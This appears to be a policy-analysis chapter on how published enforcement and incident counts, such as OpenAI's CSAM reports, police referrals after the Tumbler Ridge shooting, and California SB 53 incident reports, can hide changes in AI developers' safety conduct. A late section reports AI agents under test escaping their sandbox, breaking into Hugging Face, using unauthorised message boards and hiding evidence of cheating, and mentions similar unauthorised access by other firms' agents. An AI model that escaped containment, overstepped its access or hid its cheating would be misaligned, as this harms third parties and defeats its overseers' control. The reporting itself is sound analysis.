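| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

The 2024 figures also appear in OpenAI's letter answering questions from the US Senate about intimate images shared without consent. Between the 2024 and 2025 figures, the number of reports rose 80-fold, which attracted attention, while the number of pieces of content rose 23-fold. If OpenAI had still averaged 3.4 pieces per report in 2025, it would have filed about 22,000 reports instead of 75,000. OpenAI may have changed how it groups material, or it may have found more cases that involved a single image.

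Neither unit gives the number of separate offenders or images. OpenAI may file several reports about one user, and its count includes supplemental reports, which add information about especially serious cases. It can also count the same image twice if the image appears in two accounts.

According to the WIRED article *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025), an OpenAI spokesperson attributed the rise to investment in review capacity towards the end of 2024, more products that accepted image uploads, and the growing popularity of its products. Only the first is a change in OpenAI's safety conduct, since the other two concern the design and size of its service. OpenAI did not say how much each contributed, so its explanation is plausible but does not show how much stricter the company became.

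The table leaves out the second halves of 2024 and 2025. The 2024 gap matters more because it includes the months when OpenAI says it was adding review capacity. A sudden jump that autumn would support the company's explanation better than steady growth over the whole year would. NCMEC publishes yearly totals for each company, so a reader can estimate a second-half figure by subtracting OpenAI's first-half figure from the yearly total, if both organisations treat supplemental reports the same way.

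NCMEC's figures also allow a partial check on OpenAI's count. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* cites press coverage of NCMEC's data that attributed 75,000 AI-related reports to OpenAI in the first half of 2025. That figure closely matches OpenAI's own count of 75,027, unlike many of the paired platform records. The match confirms that OpenAI filed the reports, but it gives no information about the cases OpenAI missed.

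#### A new detection tool and a 24-hour pause

OpenAI changed its approach again in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the company estimated that a new image classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool but find about as many abusive ones, so a flagged image would be about twice as likely to show abuse.

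OpenAI staff review potential abuse after a classifier flags it. A much more precise classifier could halve the number of images they have to check. But if they were already rejecting the false alarms, the number of reports to NCMEC may hardly change, so the total would hide the improvement.

OpenAI also began to warn ChatGPT users who look for abuse material. It removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours. After repeated violations, it can restrict the account for longer and eventually close it or report the user to the authorities. Some users who would previously have lost their accounts may now get a pause first, but OpenAI publishes no worldwide ban total that could show this change. If OpenAI keeps its 2025 reporting rules, its EU report could count both warnings and pauses under "suspension".

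### Amazon's reports about training data

Amazon's figures are unusual because the cause of a large rise later became public. NCMEC's reporting form has a box labelled "Generative AI". In the first half of 2025, companies ticked it in 485,000 reports, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000, and *The New York Times* presented the total as evidence of a flood of AI-generated abuse images.

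Bloomberg discovered in January 2026 that all of Amazon's reports came from scanning the data it used to train its models. Amazon looked for matches with known abuse material and deliberately set a low threshold for a match, which produced many false positives. It said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated images. Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, had studied how companies used the box and knew that its meaning varied, but she could not work out what Amazon's number meant until Bloomberg's article appeared.

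Amazon's conduct had changed, and its count rose because the company was searching its own data. Readers noticed the rise but attributed it to offenders using AI. Journalists and lawmakers relied on that wrong explanation for half a year.

The full-year total for 2025 depends heavily on which reports are counted. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) gives 1.5 million AI-linked reports, of which 1.1 million came from Amazon's AI business and contained no information that investigators could act on. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) gives a figure of more than 400,000, which apparently excludes Amazon's reports. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts about 182,000 reports in which offenders possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material. These figures are, respectively, about 22 times, six times and less than three times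 the 67,000 reports of 2024. All three comparisons are rough, because the 2024 total may include some of the 30,759 reports that Amazon's AI business filed that year.

A change in the law can affect report counts in the same way as a change in company practice. Online platforms filed 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC attributes the rise to the REPORT Act, a 2024 law that made such reports compulsory, and says the new figures give a more realistic picture of the crime.

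### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Google, Meta and Microsoft also report to NCMEC, as MediaPost notes, but their AI products are part of much larger businesses. Google publishes the number of reports it files without saying how many concern AI. Meta's main enforcement count covers Facebook and Instagram, so it does not separately show how the company responds to misuse of its chatbot. A company that files a million reports a year, 10,000 of them about its chatbot, could stop reporting chatbot users and its total would fall by only 1%.

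NCMEC's yearly data can be more useful than a company's own total when the AI business files under a separate name, as X.AI LLC and Amazon AI Services do. Amazon's own report also gives separate figures for some services. In 2025, Amazon Photos reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts, so counting images instead of accounts makes the problem look about seven times as large.

NCMEC also assesses whether reports are useful, which the developers' totals do not show. In 2025, more than half of the reports from X.AI, Amazon AI Services and Character Technologies, the company behind the Character.AI chatbots, lacked enough information to work out where the offence took place, compared with a little over 10% across the technology industry. Senator Charles Grassley wrote to technology companies about inadequate reports, according to The Washington Times (2026).

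By early 2026, NCMEC had seen significant improvements at X.AI and Amazon AI Services, whose reports led to more referrals that the police could use. If a developer improved its reports in this way but filed the same number, its published total would not show the change.

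## Changes in AI developers' conduct that no published count records

A published total can hide a change only in conduct that it counts. AI developers also make safety decisions for which they publish no count, such as whether to tell the police about a user who seems dangerous. OpenAI appears not to have published a count of these police referrals before 30 October 2026.

A reader who suspects that a total is hiding a change can ask for a finer breakdown. If no count exists, there is nothing to break down, and the reader has to learn of the change elsewhere, such as from a journalist or the company itself. Even with a published count, a change would be hard to see if OpenAI merged that count with its far more numerous child-safety reports.

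### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenarios of gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the posts, according to Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap*, a law-journal article on reporting online threats. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. In February 2026, the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI told the authorities about the account only after the killings.

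Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to a meeting, and two days later, on 26 February, the company sent them a letter. In it, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. She added that OpenAI had since made its criteria "more flexible", because a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account.

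The wording suggests that reviewers used to look for signs of a plan and can now act on signs of a risk, though the risk must still be imminent and credible. Outsiders know how the change would have affected this one account, but because O'Leary did not quote either version of the criteria, they don't know how many others it affects.

It is also unclear exactly when OpenAI loosened its criteria for alerting police. O'Leary wrote that the company had brought in outside experts "several months ago" to help refine them. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that OpenAI did not answer repeated questions about the date. Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* presented the looser criteria as a new promise and noted that it was unclear whether they would apply outside Canada. A reader who relied on that article would look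 for the effect from March 2026 onwards, although it had probably begun in 2025.

If the criteria did change before the shooting, OpenAI apparently did not apply the new ones to accounts it had already banned, since it referred the attacker's account only after the shooting. The attacker had also opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released the attacker's name. A ban total would include the first account but would not show that the same person was still using the service.

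### Why a ban total would not reveal the looser threshold

OpenAI decides separately whether to ban a user and whether to refer them to the police. Suppose it bans 2,000 accounts for violent content in a half-year. It might refer 20 of those users under strict criteria and 120 under looser ones, but the ban total would be the same. Splitting that total by week, country or type of threat would not reveal the difference, because each ban, including the one on the attacker's account, counts once whether or not a referral follows.

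Referrals are also much rarer than bans. According to OpenAI's April 2026 post *Our commitment to community safety*, most enforcement, including bans for violence, stays between the company and the user, and only a limited subset of cases gets an in-depth investigation. The post describes the referral criteria in much the same terms as the letter but does not give the number of investigations or referrals.

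OpenAI can set its own threshold for reporting threats because neither American nor Canadian law requires it to report them. Van Dort explains that both countries' laws allow a company to disclose user data in an emergency, and contrasts this with child-safety reports to NCMEC, which are compulsory. NCMEC's own figures give readers a second record of those reports, but no central body collects threat referrals.

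Van Dort proposes that companies send serious threats to a similar tipline, where experts would decide whether to involve the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, has called for a single national threshold, arguing that companies cannot be trusted to set their own. The main objection concerns privacy and safety, since police may turn up at the homes of people who have done nothing illegal. A tipline would also produce an outside count of what companies report.

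### Requests from governments

Every six months, OpenAI publishes the number of government requests for user data it has received. Readers can easily mistake this figure for a count of referrals, in which OpenAI itself approaches the authorities about a user. Even Van Dort cites OpenAI's policy on government requests as its policy for reporting to the police, although OpenAI (2026) wrote that document solely for officials who ask for data.

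| Requests received | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For account details, such as a name or email address | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| For content, such as the text of conversations | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency requests | 1 | 10 | 28 |
| Total | 71 | 309 | 794 |

The total grew elevenfold in eighteen months, but this could have happened without any referrals. ChatGPT gained users, and more investigators may have learned that its records can serve as evidence. The table excludes American national-security requests because the law allows companies to publish them only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported a range of 0–249 for the second half of 2025.

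OpenAI's decision in June 2025 not to contact the police could not have changed the number of emergency requests it received, although these requests look most like referrals because both concern danger to life. The company also turns down many emergency requests. In the second half of 2025, it received ten and disclosed data in response to one.

The number of content requests is a poor substitute for a count of referrals, because a looser referral threshold could raise or lower it. It could rise if police who receive a tip from OpenAI come back with a warrant for the full conversations, or fall if the tips already contain what the police need.

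### The first referral figure

O'Leary had promised more transparency about OpenAI's reports to the police. Eight months later, on 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement from July to September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, no breakdown by country or type of threat, and no number of users or conversations from which to calculate a referral rate.

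This figure comes from well after the criteria changed, so it cannot show how the change affected referrals. OpenAI may have made 20 referrals a quarter under the old criteria, or 190. Even with a quarterly series, small shifts would be hard to see. If referrals were independent random events averaging 200 a quarter, the control limits would be about 158 and 242, and the smallest visible change would be about 21%. Real referrals probably vary more, which would widen the limits.

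A breakdown of referrals by country would need to specify whether it assigns each one by the location of the agency contacted or of the suspect. One of the two cases OpenAI linked to as examples concerned a farmer in Brazil accused of discussing plans to kill his son, which his lawyer denies. According to Rijo, OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. OpenAI could count this referral as American or Brazilian.

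OpenAI also promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. That period falls entirely after the change in criteria, so the report will not show the effect of the change unless OpenAI adds older figures. The company has not committed to publishing referral totals in the report.

*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports another change in the same six months. In October, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would, within weeks, be able to end a conversation automatically if the user seemed fixated on violence, and that it might pause an account after several such endings. A half-yearly referral total would therefore combine at least four months without these measures and at most two with them. If the total used the same definition as the July to September figure, readers could subtract that figure from it to get a rough number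 for the last quarter.

A fall in referrals in that quarter would still be ambiguous, because ending a conversation early might calm some users but could also stop others from revealing plans that would have led to a referral. Readers would need at least the number of conversations ended to distinguish these effects. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not give that number or the number of accounts paused or banned.

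### Safety measures that work through the model

Much of a chatbot developer's safety work changes what the model answers, without any step against a user. A developer can do this in several ways:

- **Refusal training.** During training, the developer teaches the model to decline certain requests or to leave dangerous details out of its answers. OpenAI trains its models to refuse instructions and planning help that could enable violence, while still discussing violence in history, news or fiction.
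- **Filters.** Separate software checks the user's request or the model's answer and can block either. A developer can tighten or loosen a filter without retraining the model.
- **Rerouting.** A classifier judges how risky a request is, and the system sends risky ones to a weaker model. The user still gets an answer, but from a model with less ability to help with something dangerous.

A safety-action count includes none of these changes, because the developer has not banned, removed or reported anything. Suppose a developer lowers its classifier's threshold, so that it reroutes 4% of requests instead of 1%. Its ban total could stay the same, and the affected users might notice only that some answers had become worse.

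If a developer told users each time it rerouted one of their requests, they could rephrase a harmless question or complain about a mistake. They would still not know how often other users' requests were rerouted, or whether rerouting had become more common since the previous month. Researchers could collect notices from many volunteers and look for a sudden increase, provided that the developer showed a notice every time.

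Developers could publish a count of refusals, but it would be hard to interpret. If a model refuses 100,000 questions about weapons in one month and is then retrained to answer half of them without the dangerous details, refusals fall to 50,000 even though the model reveals no more dangerous information. A user who rephrases a forbidden question five times may add five refusals. It is also unclear how to count a response that answers part of a question and declines the rest.

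Unlike with referrals, outsiders can check for changes here by questioning the model themselves. A researcher can send the same set of questions before and after an update and compare the answers. The researcher would have to ask each question several times in each round, since the same prompt can produce different answers.

Such a test would miss some of OpenAI's newer measures. According to Bot Mutiny, ChatGPT is to answer more cautiously when a user's recent conversations contain warning signs of violence, and OpenAI is working to apply the same limits to anyone it predicts is under 18. A researcher with a new account and an adult's habits would not encounter these limits, so the researcher's results would not change if OpenAI later loosened them.

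### The 2026 elections in Brazil and the United States

In *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI promised to show live Associated Press vote counts for Brazil's general elections in October 2026 and the United States midterms on 3 November, along with official voting information in the United States. It prohibited political advertising and the use of its products for mass campaign messaging, and said it would act against attempts to interfere with voting. Most of these measures, like the information panels that platforms offered in 2024, would not add to a safety-action count even if OpenAI carried them out fully.

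On 20 October, two weeks before the American vote, OpenAI also disclosed that ChatGPT now produces a cartoon-style illustration instead of a realistic one if a user asks for an image that depicts election interference or may discourage people from voting. This safety change works entirely through the model's output. OpenAI did not say when it started, so a researcher could not tell whether it applied in the first round of Brazil's election on 4 October.

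OpenAI did disclose some enforcement, but as individual cases. Its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August, describes accounts that the company banned for promoting a supposed research institute in Israel while hiding their Russian origin. The case shows that OpenAI was investigating influence operations before the elections, but not whether it was investigating them more than usual.

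#### The compliance plan for Brazil's electoral court

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court ordered online services with more than five million users in the country to submit compliance plans by 16 August, according to *Brazil's Electoral Court Wants Platform Compliance Plans. Can It Enforce Them?* (Martins, 2026). The plans have a public layer and a more detailed one for the court's staff and collaborators. A company that fails to file may face direct supervision by the court or lose the right to run political advertisements. Losing that right would have little effect on OpenAI, which does not run political advertisements.

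The public version of OpenAI's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026) runs to more than 70 pages. It has chapters on court orders and complaints, coordinated fake accounts, advertising, risk assessment and the period of special restrictions around the vote. The longest chapter, about 29 pages, covers the governance of AI systems. The court's rules on this subject require safeguards against recommending a candidate, producing sexual images of candidates and bypassing the model's restrictions. They also require stress tests and labels for synthetic content.

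OpenAI's plan focuses on ChatGPT and leaves the API, which other companies use to build on its models, outside the main scope. A campaign tool that another company built with those models would therefore fall largely outside the plan. OpenAI also argued that shared conversations and public custom chatbots are too limited to make ChatGPT a social network, so the court's rules on proactive moderation and coordinated fake accounts should not apply to these features. It blacked out several passages, including some about a website-publishing tool it had launched in Brazil a month earlier.

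The plan gives researchers a fixed, dated description of what OpenAI intended to do, which they did not have for any AI developer in 2024. But OpenAI filed it before the vote, so it cannot show what the company did in October. Martins quotes the Brazilian researcher Tatiana Dourado as saying that the plans require quantitative and qualitative indicators for monitoring. If OpenAI gave the court such numbers in the restricted layer, the court may be able to compare the weeks before and after the vote, but the public cannot.

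In mid-November, OpenAI linked to the plan from its transparency page. The page included no election enforcement figures for any period, so readers could not use it to compare OpenAI's conduct before, during and after either election.

### High-stakes periods without a polling day

Elections at least have dates that the company did not choose. Even so, the Brazilian and American campaigns overlapped, so the weeks before the American vote cannot serve as an ordinary baseline for a worldwide figure. A count for one country would avoid this problem, but the developer would have to decide which country to count a covert operation under if it was run from Russia and targeted voters elsewhere.

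The boundaries are much less clear after a serious incident. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the period could begin with the ban in June 2025, the shooting in February 2026 or the press reports later that month. An analyst who starts with the shooting would treat the months just before it as normal, although OpenAI was probably already using its new criteria by then. Starting with the ban would include the change, but that date could be chosen only in hindsight, because nobody outside OpenAI knew in June 2025 that the account mattered.

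The best starting date depends on the question. A researcher studying how OpenAI responded to the shooting should start on the day it happened, because the company did not control that date. Measuring the effect of the looser criteria requires the date on which reviewers began to use them, which OpenAI has not published. Starting from an unexplained jump in a count and then searching for an event to explain it would repeat the weakness of the change-point analysis of the 2024 elections.

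The end of the period is harder to set, because public attention fades gradually and legal consequences can take years. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, seven months after the attack. The attorney general said the company had withheld the attacker's conversations from the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). A researcher could reasonably choose a length in advance, such as three months, and check whether the result holds for six. Waiting until the figures return to normal would be circular, because the period would never end if the threshold had changed permanently.

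### What letters and plans can replace

OpenAI could reply that it did disclose these changes. It explained the new referral criteria to a government, filed an election plan and announced its new limits on violent content. This is a good reply for the rules themselves. Ministers learned from O'Leary's letter which way the threshold had moved, why, and how one real case would have ended under the new version. They could not have learned any of that from a referral count, which might also have risen with the number of users or threats.

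A count of referrals would not mean much without an explanation of the criteria for making them. More than 200 referrals in a quarter could reflect careful judgement or a habit of reporting every angry message, and readers could not tell which from the count alone.

But a written rule does not show how often a company applies it. "Imminent and credible" leaves reviewers a lot of discretion, and they could become more cautious or more lenient without any change to the text. OpenAI could also keep the same criteria but halve the number of people who investigate difficult cases. Referrals might then fall, and outsiders would have no reason to ask why unless they could see a count.

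The timing of these disclosures is also a weakness. OpenAI announced its limits on violent content before they took effect, and it filed the Brazilian plan before the vote because the court had set a deadline. But it explained the change in its referral criteria only after eight people had died and ministers had demanded answers. Without the attack, OpenAI might have described the new criteria in a later post, but it had no duty to do so, and no published figure would have prompted anyone to ask.

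## How AI incidents are defined and counted

OpenAI did not have to disclose that it had changed its criteria for alerting the police, but AI developers must report some other events. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have enacted incident-reporting laws for the most powerful AI models. The EU's AI Act has its own reporting rules, and two public databases collect incidents, mostly from the news. Each law and database defines an incident differently, so the same event can be included in one count but not another.

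### California's "critical safety incident"

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report every "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES) within 15 days of discovering it. The text of the law on Counsel Stack lists four kinds:

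- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or injury. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its answers.
- A "catastrophic risk" becomes reality and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

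A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

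Many serious events fall outside this list. If thieves copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would have to report the theft under the first category only if somebody was hurt. The Tumbler Ridge shooting, in which eight people died, also appears to fall outside the list, because OpenAI had not lost control of its model and the number of victims was far below the catastrophic threshold.

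California would probably have received more incident reports in 2026 under the July 2025 wording of SB 53, even if developers had behaved in the same way. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the bill then covered any unauthorised access to weights, any loss of control that damaged property, and deception by a model even if it did not raise the risk of a catastrophe. By September, as the committee explained in a second analysis, legislators had responded to opponents by limiting some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". They also lowered the catastrophic threshold from 100 people to 50, but that change matters only for extreme events.

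The same law uses a wider definition of "critical safety incident" in its whistleblower protections. That part, which FindLaw reproduces, includes a theft of model weights even if it causes only property damage. An employee's job can therefore include preventing "critical safety incidents" that the company does not have to report.

The deadlines also affect the count. The 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that monitors its models less closely will discover fewer incidents and have to file fewer reports. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, but that authority can be the police instead of OES. The law is not entirely clear about whether the developer must also report to OES. If it doesn't have to, the most urgent incidents could be missing from the state's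 total.

### The EU, New York and the public databases

The EU's AI Act sets a much lower threshold of harm. It defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to the death of even one person, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

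The EU AI Act requires two groups of companies to report serious incidents. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, report to national authorities. They have 15 days in most cases, 10 if someone has died and 2 if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 for many uses.

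Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. CalMatters reported at the time that legislators would substantially rewrite it in 2026, largely to match California's language. The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027 and keeps a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts this with the deadlines in California and the EU code, which vary with severity. A developer with three days to report will know less about an event than one with 15, so New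 York may receive more reports of events that later turn out not to qualify. Developers may also have to report one event to several states, so adding the states' totals would count it more than once.

Two public databases track AI incidents. The AI Incident Database covers alleged harms and near misses involving an AI system. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide whether to add it. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses software to find and group news articles. It separates incidents, in which an AI system led to actual harm, from hazards, in which harm was only plausible.

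| Scheme | Who reports | Threshold of harm | Unit | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers; the public may | Death or injury in most categories; over 50 casualties or $1 billion for a catastrophe | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | A pooled annual report |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Large frontier developers | Largely as in California | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | An annual report by a state office |
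| EU, high-risk systems | Providers | One death, or serious harm of several other kinds | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days | Nothing routinely |
| EU, most capable general-purpose models | Providers | The same | Serious incident | Without undue delay | Nothing routinely |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone; editors decide | Alleged harm or near miss | Event, with news reports attached | None | Every entry |
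| OECD monitor | Nobody; software searches the news | Actual harm, with plausible harm listed separately | Event or series of events | None | Every entry |

### The Hugging Face break-in as a counting problem

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps without supervision. OpenAI let outside researchers study what the agents had done. The researchers published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

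The records of the break-in contain at least six quantities that someone could reasonably count:

| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Incidents, as OpenAI defined the period (7–13 July) | 1 |
| Companies whose systems the agents compromised | 2, including OpenAI |
| AI models involved | 2 or 3, depending on the source |
| Agents that joined the attack | About 700 |
| Agents that used an unauthorised message board | About 1,200 |
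| Automated actions in the attack | More than 17,000 |

The agent numbers come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators. The number of actions comes from Hugging Face, as cited in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

Counting the escapes as one incident is reasonable. The agents shared information, most of them ran on the same model, and the same containment failure let them all escape. Counting 700 incidents would suggest 700 separate failures, and a single bad week would then outweigh years of other events.

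But counting such a break-in as one incident hides its scale. If one OpenAI agent carried out a break-in one year and 700 carried out another together the next, OpenAI's annual incident count would stay the same even though its control over its agents had become much worse. California's reporting form might not correct this. According to the section of the law on Counsel Stack, the form must cover the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model, but it does not have to cover how many agents took part or how many organisations they affected.

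OpenAI also chose the incident's dates, defining it as lasting from 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt notes that, by the company's account, agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's systems continued after 13 July. Over a longer period, the event might count as several incidents, or as one that lasted more than two months.

#### Which definitions include it

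California's count does not include the break-in. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of OES told a state hearing that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody died or was injured, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so the break-in could have counted only under the fourth category, deception of the developer.

KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion may be narrower than that, because it covers tests designed to provoke deception of the developer, and OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. The investigators' findings, published 16 days after Snow's statement, describe agents that tried to hide evidence of cheating but rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. To count under the law, the deception would also have to show a materially higher risk of a catastrophe.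 Snow's conclusion may well be right, but it depends on a judgement that the developer normally makes first, when it decides whether to report.

The break-in would have been more likely to count under the July 2025 draft of SB 53, either as a loss of control that damaged property or as deception, which did not carry the extra condition in that draft. It could also qualify as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU's code of practice, but the main model involved was unreleased, and it is less clear how the EU rules treat unreleased models. New York's amended law was not yet in force, and it is similar enough to California's that a different result is unlikely. Both public databases' definitions are broad enough to include the break-in, probably as one incident with many articles attached.

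The choice of unit can determine whether an event reaches California's threshold for catastrophic risk, which requires enough harm from a "single incident". Suppose an attack by 700 agents caused $1.4 billion in damage. It would pass the $1 billion threshold if counted as one incident, but not if counted as 700 incidents of $2 million each. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* raises a similar concern about deaths that one model causes through separate channels and at different times. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have reduced this problem because it also counted harm from a single "scheme, or course of conduct".

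OES has a reasonable argument for a high threshold, since an office that receives thousands of minor reports may overlook a serious one. Its spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". But in 2026 the threshold also excluded incidents that were not minor. Agents at Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and SB 53 did not cover those cases either. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, said that his earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

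### What California's annual report can show

The public cannot read the individual reports that developers file. California exempts them from its public-records law, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes the submission portal as confidential. The main public record will be an annual Cal OES report, first due on 1 January 2027 according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

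That report will contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents OES has reviewed since the previous report. It must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security. OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public. An incident that a developer reports in November and OES reviews in February will appear a year later than if OES had reviewed it in November. The total can therefore change with how fast OES works and how many public reports it reviews.

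Pooling incident counts across developers hides changes at individual developers. Suppose one developer reports four incidents in the first year and one in the second, while another goes from one to four. The state would report five incidents in each year. The first developer might have improved its controls or stopped reporting some incidents, and the second might have become careless or started looking harder for them. Readers could not detect any of this from the totals, and even a full account of the five incidents might not help if OES had to remove the details that identify the companies.

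The total is even less informative when incidents are few. If incidents were independent random events averaging four a year, the control limits described earlier would run from zero to ten. The total would have to reach 11 to stand out, and even a drop to zero would stay within the limits.

#### How many developers the total combines

In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI could identify only two frontier developers from public information, xAI and OpenAI, and only OpenAI had enough revenue to count as a large one. Anonymity offers little protection with so few developers, because if the state reports one incident, each company knows whether it was its own and, if not, whose it was. Journalists who have heard about an incident at one of them could probably identify the company too. OES might respond by withholding details or even the number of incidents, and readers would then learn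 less than they would if there were more developers.

The institute's count is almost certainly too low by now. Developers have trained many more models since January, and the computing power used to fine-tune a model counts towards the threshold. Anthropic was not on the institute's list, but it published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, which suggests it expected the law to apply. The law does not require California to publish a list of covered developers, and developers often keep their computing figures secret, so outsiders cannot give an exact number. If OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI were all covered, the total would still combine only about five companies, with perhaps a few more from abroad.

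The group of covered developers can also change from year to year. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as published by Public.Law, requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend annually whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report from November, includes which companies the law should cover and how to sort incoming incident information among the choices California still faces. If legislators doubled the number of covered developers, the incident total might double too.

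A federal rule could have the opposite effect. OES may recognise a federal reporting requirement that is at least as strict as California's, and developers may then comply with the federal requirement instead. That requirement does not have to include reporting to California. If several developers switched, the state's total could fall sharply even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

#### What a zero would mean

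The first report may contain no incidents. That could be because the models were safe, the reporting threshold was high, developers did not look for incidents, or developers broke the law by not reporting them. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

To deter developers from deliberately withholding incident reports, the law sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation (National Law Review, *California’s SB 53*, 2026) and protects employees who reveal that their company failed to report. The attorney general will publish a separate annual summary of whistleblower reports, also anonymised and aggregated. If that summary included complaints about unreported incidents, readers would have reason to distrust a count of zero in the incident summary, but they could not tell which company the complaints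 concerned.

California is also under pressure to change its rules. In August, OpenAI called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez linked the request to the Hugging Face break-in (*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). In September, the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited agents that had worked to defeat AI companies' security protocols. The year's legislative session also produced a framework for independent AI audits (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). In November, the state announced its next steps on mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

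Audits could find incidents that a developer missed. A wider definition would include events like the break-in, but the new totals would not be comparable with the old ones unless OES recalculated the earlier figures. OES could add only events that somebody had reported, and developers had no duty to report events below the old threshold.

### Why news-based counts follow press attention

The public databases avoid California's secrecy, and their entries usually name the company, but their counts also depend on press interest. Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 harmful events in one year and 2% reach a database through the press, so it lists 20. If the number of events falls to 800 the next year, but greater interest in AI doubles the share to 4%, the database lists 32. Its count has risen by 60% even though harmful events fell by 20%.

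The Hugging Face case shows how attention to one event can reveal others. In the weeks after it, Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own incidents. Reuters then connected OpenAI to agents that had taken over a German website in May, which nobody had previously reported. A database that counts incidents by publication date would show a surge in late summer. One that counts them by event date would have to raise its May figure months later, so its counts for the most recent months will usually be too low.

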